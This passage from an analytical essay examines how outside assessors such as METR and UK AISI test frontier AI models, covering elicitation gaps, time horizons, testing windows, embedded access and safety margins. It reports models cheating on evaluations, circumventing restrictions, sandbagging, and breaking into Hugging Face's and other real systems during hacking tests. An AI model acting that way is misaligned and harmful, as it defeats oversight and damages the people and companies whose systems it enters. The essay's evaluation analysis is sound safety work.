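The shortage of hard tasks makes the scoring problem worse. With the same slope as before, horizons of 11.3, 71 and 270 hours correspond to success rates of roughly 52%, 83% and 93% on ten-hour tasks. Near the top of that range, reclassifying a few attempts can add a hundred hours or more to the estimated horizon. METR does not consider its tasks reliable anywhere near 270 hours, and it did not regard any of the three figures as robust.

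The standard figure of 11.3 hours may well be too low. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that it puts OpenAI's newest model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. The two could be level, since developers don't all advance at the same pace, but OpenAI's model probably cheated on some tasks it could have done honestly, which would lower the figure. Undetected cheating would have the opposite effect and make even 11.3 hours too high.

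### What a longer window would change

Extra time helps most when testers have done too little elicitation, as with o1-preview in 2024. A clearer prompt might also have kept Mythos 5 from misreading some of its instructions. But METR did not name weak elicitation as the reason it could not set an upper limit for either model in June.

An extra week would have done little about the shortage of hard tasks, because assessors have to design them and time people on them months before the model arrives. An assessor with enough hard tasks could learn a good deal even in a short window. Better elicitation increases the need for hard tasks, because the model then passes more of the tasks the assessor already has.

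More time could have improved the scoring of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions affect how often a model cheats. With another two weeks, it could have closed the loopholes, stated the rules more firmly and rerun the affected tasks. Success or failure without cheating would have been informative. But the model might have found new loopholes, and someone would have had to read the new transcripts to check.

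These problems also distort the result in different ways. Weak elicitation lowers the score. When a model passes nearly every task, its score may be accurate, but the testers can't tell how much more it can do. Cheating can raise or lower the estimate, depending on how the testers count it.

### Trends and developers' evidence in place of a bound

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, and so would not allow OpenAI to fully automate AI research or reach the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. It based this judgment on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR's results for Mythos 5 were consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, as was a small amount of evidence from Anthropic.

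GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 2.7 hours in November 2025. If horizons double every four months, a model seven months later should reach roughly nine hours, close to 11.3 hours. A horizon of 71 hours would have required a doubling every month and a half, and 270 hours a doubling nearly every month. Either would have been a sharp break from the growth METR had measured since 2019.

This is a reasonable argument, but part of the agreement comes from METR's convention of counting cheating as failure. METR did this for earlier models too, so the estimate that does the same for the new model fits the trend better. A trend is also least useful for detecting a sudden jump, which an assessor most needs to catch. Mythos 5 would presumably have done well on the 38 tasks whether it was on the trend or far above it, so METR's test results could not show which was true without Anthropic's evidence.

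By September, some assessments had come to rely mainly on evidence from developers. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, it relied primarily on what Anthropic told it, along with background information about trends and earlier models. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a member of the team that gathers information on AI research and development. METR had ten business days of access to run its own tests, which only complemented the information from Anthropic.

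No outside assessor could run 212 benchmarks well in ten days, so this is a sensible use of the time. But under-elicitation is still a problem, because Anthropic's scores are also lower bounds. If Anthropic's staff used a poor set-up, METR's assessment will have the same error.

### Claude Opus 5.5

Three weeks later, METR (2026) published its assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, for which it again had ten business days of access. METR asked whether using the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already dramatically accelerated that research while Anthropic was developing the model. Capability tests can help answer the first question, but an assessor needs Anthropic's records and staff to answer the second because it is about the company's recent past.

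METR tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks. One, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, tests conceptual reasoning using a dataset of rated arguments. Another, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, is a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains that contestants may change only the training method. Since May 2024, they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 documented steps.

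A contest like this partly avoids the shortage of hard tasks, because it has no maximum score and a stronger model can keep looking for further speed-ups. Testers can also compare models with people by cost. In July, METR (2026) proposed measuring an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than AI agents. It estimated that each further 1% improvement in the speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. But the result still depends on elicitation, since a model with a better scaffold might find speed-ups that METR's runs missed.

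Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 was at or slightly above Mythos 5.1 in AI research and remained far from replacing the company's research scientists and engineers. Its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI. Anthropic said the findings from external testing were consistent with this. METR made more limited claims in its summary, calling the evaluation preliminary and saying it did not mean to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's text before METR signed off on it.

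In November, METR published the results of a much deeper investigation inside Anthropic. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the results as showing that capabilities there had advanced about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, believes Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. Ten days of testing a single model could hardly have revealed this, no matter how good the elicitation was.

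METR's assessment of the next model followed the same pattern as in September. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, mainly because of the new model's speedrun result and information from Anthropic. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but said it was uncertain about this.

### METR's harder tasks in November 2026

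By November, METR had built some of the tasks it lacked in June, and Kinniment and colleagues could again report a horizon for public models. The shortage is therefore not permanent, but the new tasks may not stay useful for long. If the longest horizon keeps doubling at its current pace, it will grow tenfold within a year, from 27 hours to 270, or nearly seven working weeks. Having two people attempt each of 50 tasks of that length would take about 27,000 hours and cost more than eight million dollars at the hourly rate the forum post implies.

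Comparing models with people is also becoming a less useful way to measure ability. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people it tested. Task length still measures how long a person would need, but testers can no longer assume that a model that outperforms those people is close to them in ability.

The remaining weaknesses are mostly in work that requires judgement, which is harder to score. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people when METR asked them to rate philosophical arguments. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff found none of these useful, but newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from clearly below it a year earlier.

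A computer can check thousands of programs overnight, but staff have to read each proposed evaluation and judge its quality. Tasks graded by people will usually produce fewer results, and those results depend partly on who does the grading. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. This seriously limits an assessor who uses trends in place of an upper limit.

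In the same week as METR's update, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original set. An assessor who extrapolates from checkable tasks could therefore overstate how close a model is to automating research, even if weak elicitation has made the model's score on those tasks too low.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the models did this on their own while trying to cheat on a hacking benchmark. They used at least three previously unknown security flaws across the two companies' systems.

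METR's June assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol did not measure hacking, but other assessors did. The UK AI Security Institute found that the model could consistently take over a simulated company network. Irregular reported that during its tests the model discovered multiple new flaws in real products, including widely used software and mobile devices.

Epoch AI argues that such results should have led people to expect that leading models with their safeguards disabled could carry out an attack like this one, although the exact details would have been hard to predict. It also cites tests in which Claude Mythos found and exploited flaws in realistic software. The argument is fairly strong because the individual skills had all appeared in tests before the incident, so GPT-5.6 Sol is a poor example of a model whose hacking ability assessors understated.

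Some surprise was still reasonable after these tests. The institute's simulated networks have no defenders, so success there did not show how a model would do against a real company. Finding a flaw in a product is also different from combining several flaws to reach a particular company. Epoch AI made its case the day after OpenAI's announcement, when it was easier to see which of many test results mattered.

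There had also been signs that GPT-5.6 Sol might attempt something like this. METR had reported that the model cheated at a record rate. According to Transformer, OpenAI's system card described it as overly persistent and prone to circumventing restrictions. In about one in 400 real coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, it did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. The UK institute had also described a model that, when accidentally given an impossible hacking task, tried to get into the testing infrastructure and set off a security alert.

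In June, METR had found it reassuring that this misbehaviour was so overt and that OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR reasoned that more serious tendencies would probably come to light as well. OpenAI did report the July incident, which fits that view, but it had not prevented the models from breaking into another company's systems.

The incident also shows a weakness in using trends in place of an upper limit. Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored far above the earlier trend on Epoch AI's index, which combines hacking benchmarks, so an assessor who had assumed steady progress in hacking would have underestimated both models. METR had applied its trend argument only to software and research, where the argument may well have been right.

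The incident is harder to interpret because it involved both GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased OpenAI model, so it doesn't show what GPT-5.6 Sol could have done alone. The test results that Epoch AI cites are for GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos models, and don't measure what the stronger model could do. An assessment timed to a model's release would have come too late for the stronger model, which could already help attack another company while OpenAI was still using it internally.

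## Minimum testing periods, long-term access and safety margins

The simplest remedy for short tests is to require longer ones, and the EU comes close to doing so. Under its code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most evaluation methods and most systemic risks, the large-scale dangers that EU law associates with the most capable models. That is twice as long as METR had with Claude Opus 5.5 and nearly seven times as long as UK AISI had with Claude Opus 4.6.

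The 20-day minimum appears only in the code, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act. A developer that allows less time has therefore not automatically broken the law. The Act itself is binding, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, with two years' grace for models already on the market, according to Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a legal blog. From 2 August 2026, the Act as adopted lets the European Commission fine developers for breaching those duties.

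Signatories also have exceptions. The word "most" allows some shorter tests. A signatory may use a less advanced method if it conclusively rules out a risk, and it can skip outside evaluators for a model that closely resembles one already counted as safe. These exceptions make sense for minor updates, but they depend on someone having measured the capability well, because a low score from a rushed test could be used to justify rushing the next one.

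AEF-1, a standard from 2025, sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues quote one of them, "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". They point out that neither AEF-1 nor the EU code spells out when an assessor needs which kind of access, and propose three levels:

| Level | What the assessor can do | Information about the model | Suited to |
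|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the answers, possibly from a version that doesn't refuse | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also fine-tune the model and see some of its internal numbers | Substantial | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Also inspect and change everything inside the model | Comprehensive | Step changes, or releases that depend on the results |

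The level of access may matter more than the number of days. In the experiments with locked models, fine-tuning on a single demonstration often brought out a hidden skill, while Cedar still looked harmless when it was only prompted. A week at AL2 could therefore reveal more than a month at AL1, if the assessor already has good demonstrations.

### What 20 business days would have changed

A minimum period would probably have helped most with o1-preview, because many of its failures still looked fixable when METR's six days ended. More time would also have helped the testers in the sandbagging trial, who missed Oak because they didn't have time to fine-tune it on tasks with tools.

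GPT-5 is a less encouraging case for minimum testing periods. METR had access to it for four weeks before release, or exactly 20 business days. The later surprises concerned hacking, which other testers had covered. ARTEMIS, the scaffold that did best with GPT-5 on the university network, appeared in a paper four months after the release, and no plausible minimum period would have been long enough for testers to use it.

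By 2026, assessors often faced limits other than time. METR needed harder tasks to test Claude Mythos 5, and SecureBio needed a version of GPT-5.5 that didn't refuse requests.

Large token budgets would also use up much of the period. Running 1,000 long hacking attempts, 50 at a time, could take 19 of the 28 calendar days, so testers who found a broken tool after ten days wouldn't have time to rerun all the attempts.

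### Access that depends on consent

A minimum testing period only helps an assessor that has access to the model, and developers give UK AISI access voluntarily. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Three days later, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

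The report rests largely on unnamed sources, and neither company had replied to Kelly's request for confirmation. The reported request was also for a delay, not a permanent refusal. But if the delay lasts past the release, assessors have only the public product to test. Charnock and colleagues explain that such testers can't switch off the product's safeguards, which may hide what the model can do, and that limits on use may leave them with too few runs for reliable statistics.

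Some outside testing continued, since METR had ten business days with Opus 5.5. But METR was looking at AI research, while UK AISI has done much of the work on how hacking scores rise with larger budgets. If UK AISI gets models late, developers lose an early check on hacking, the field where small budgets understate capabilities the most.

### Assessors inside the company

Another approach is to give outside evaluators ongoing access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can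 require them to redact certain sensitive details.

Anthropic reasons that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore lets outsiders see the material and report their conclusions.

OpenAI made a similar announcement in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It had reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two groups that study what happens inside models, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

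METR published two assessments of Anthropic sixteen days apart, with very different access for each. For the October assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal August report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic still had the right to veto the review under terms agreed before the October announcement, but it made no redactions.

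Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models had been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

This relies mostly on capability testing. If a model is safe mainly because there are things it can't do, a test that understates its abilities removes the main reason for believing it safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

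For the November assessment, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a list of the records they saw, which included training measurements, the computing power used for each kind of training, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one.

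No short test of a finished model would have produced any of this. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The scores of unreleased models make that argument hard to maintain.

METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August, the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it made the speedup seem further below two than Anthropic believed it was.

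### What long access did not settle

METR never ran the unreleased models. Brinsa writes that it neither asked for nor received access, so it relied on Anthropic's scores, which, like any others, are lower bounds on what the models can do. This matters less for a study of growth than for a study of danger. If Anthropic's tests understate capabilities by the same amount every year, the measured growth rate is still correct. But if its staff have become better at elicitation, part of the measured growth reflects that improvement rather than more capable models.

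In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, compared with 1.4 times when models from all developers were included. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR offered for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making the later rise look steeper than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. After eleven weeks of work inside the company, it was still unclear which explanation was right.

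Outside readers can check even less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that it had relied on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz notes that the missing parts include the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which bears directly on whether the acceleration will continue. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster.

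That is a drawback of publishing them, but outsiders do find errors when they can see the evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on automated research, working mainly from documents. It found that the company's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It also thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk. Because parts of the November evidence were redacted, nobody outside METR could check those parts for similar mistakes.

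Preparing records for an outsider can itself turn up problems. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff found a set that their first search had missed. It included a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

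Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, so neither the company nor its outside assessors appear to have known about this incident when they judged the model. A longer access window would not necessarily have exposed it, because the evidence was in the logs of a different test and someone had to go through Anthropic's records to find it. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

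Long access does not require many staff. Two and a half people for eleven weeks is about 27 person-weeks. Doing the same at four companies twice a year would take roughly 220, or about five people working full-time for a year. METR is funded by donations (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), but paying five salaries is probably a smaller obstacle than getting companies to agree to the access and finding people who know enough to use it.

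### Setting the warning level below the danger level

A developer can also assume that its tests will miss something and act before a score looks dangerous. If danger begins at a capability of T, the developer sets a warning level W somewhere below it. A score above W then leads to stronger safeguards or a closer look. The distance between the two is the safety margin:

m = T − W

Suppose a model scores S, just under the warning level, and the test missed an amount g, the elicitation gap. The model's real capability is S + g, which is less than W + g. To be sure that this is below T, the developer needs

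m ≥ g

A developer can't tell whether its safety margin is wide enough without estimating how far its tests understate a model's capability. A ten-point margin is enough if the tests understate the model's score by three points, but not if they understate it by thirty, as the minimal set-up did for GPT-6.2 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

The margin also has to last until the next test. People may find better ways to use the model in the meantime, and the developer may start using a stronger one internally. If d is the most that capability could rise before the next test, the condition becomes

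m ≥ g + d

Because time horizons grow exponentially, the safety margin is a ratio. Suppose danger begins at a horizon of 100 hours and the developer tests every six months. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they could grow about 3.2-fold between tests. METR's most generous corrections roughly doubled the measured horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If a test understated the horizon by that much, the developer would have to act at a measured horizon of 100 / (2 × 3.2), or about 16 hours. On UK AISI's hacking tasks, a larger token budget raised the best models' horizons sevenfold. With a gap that large, the developer would have to act at about 4.5 hours.

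The two sets of tasks differ and the institute uses a stricter success rate, so these numbers are only an illustration. But changing only the estimate of the gap lowered the warning level by more than two-thirds.

### Anthropic's early warning threshold

Anthropic published Risk Reports under its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February and August 2026. The August report covered models that existed on 15 July, including an unreleased model slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. For automated research, Anthropic has an early warning threshold for dramatic acceleration, which it has been judging by whether AI has doubled the pace of its progress.

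In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In one respect, the safety margin worked as it should, because the warning came while the risk was still low.

It also shows that a warning threshold is hard to apply to something so difficult to measure. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates of the acceleration by October ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. The threshold of two is in the middle of that range. A company that waits for proof that it has crossed such a threshold may wait a long time. It is more cautious to act once the company can no longer rule out having crossed it, as OpenAI did with Astra's hacking ability in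 August.

OpenAI had likewise treated GPT-5 as High capability in biology without definitive evidence. If it had done the same for hacking, GPT-5 would have needed stronger safeguards in that area from the first day, and it would have mattered much less whether XBOW had really found a gap.

A wide safety margin causes false alarms. With as many spurious failures as METR saw in its o1-preview work, a model that scores 30% might be capable of 79%, so a margin that covered the worst case would be 49 points wide. Many harmless models would fall within that margin, and developers would have to either add expensive safeguards to all of them or start dismissing the warnings.

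Testing again later can narrow the margin, and the results are sometimes reassuring. METR wrote in its May review that, on the evidence in the February Risk Report alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It agreed because of evidence that arrived after the release. METR's own tests had found limits to the model's abilities, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research.

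A lack of public reports is weaker evidence about misuse, because a criminal who finds a better scaffold has no reason to publish it. Re-testing helps only if the developer can still act on a bad result. A developer can add safeguards to a model on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

### The case against longer testing

Developers object to longer tests because they delay releases. At the current rate of doubling, the best time horizon in the industry grows by about a fifth in four weeks, so a company that waits that long while its rivals don't will fall noticeably behind. Extending a test from ten business days to 20 adds two weeks, which would put the company about half as far behind. Assessors could avoid the delay by starting earlier, but they would have to test an unfinished model.

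Frequent releases make minimum testing periods harder to meet. METR's assessments of Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 came out three weeks apart. If METR had spent 20 business days on each, the testing periods would have overlapped by about a week, and it would have had to divide its staff or hire more.

Deeper access also brings security risks. Charnock and colleagues warn that assessors who can fine-tune a model and probe its safeguards learn how to get around them, and that someone who works with several companies may carry know-how from one to another. They think the usual precautions of other industries, such as accounts that expire and rooms where auditors read documents on site, would deal with most of these risks. That seems right for documents, but it is less clear that such precautions would work for methods of bypassing safeguards, which an assessor can remember.

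A more basic objection is that a longer wait before release does nothing about risks inside the company. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, but OpenAI was already using it. The strongest model in Anthropic's August report was also internal. Counting back 20 business days from release gives no date for a model that the company never releases. For other models, a longer window may just mean more weeks of internal use before the public learns they exist.

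This is a good argument against relying on release dates, but not against giving assessors more time. METR has already tried scheduling an assessment by the calendar instead. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) describes a month-long pilot it ran in early 2026 on the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Developers could also begin the testing period when most of their staff first get access to a model. METR had those dates for Anthropic's unreleased models.
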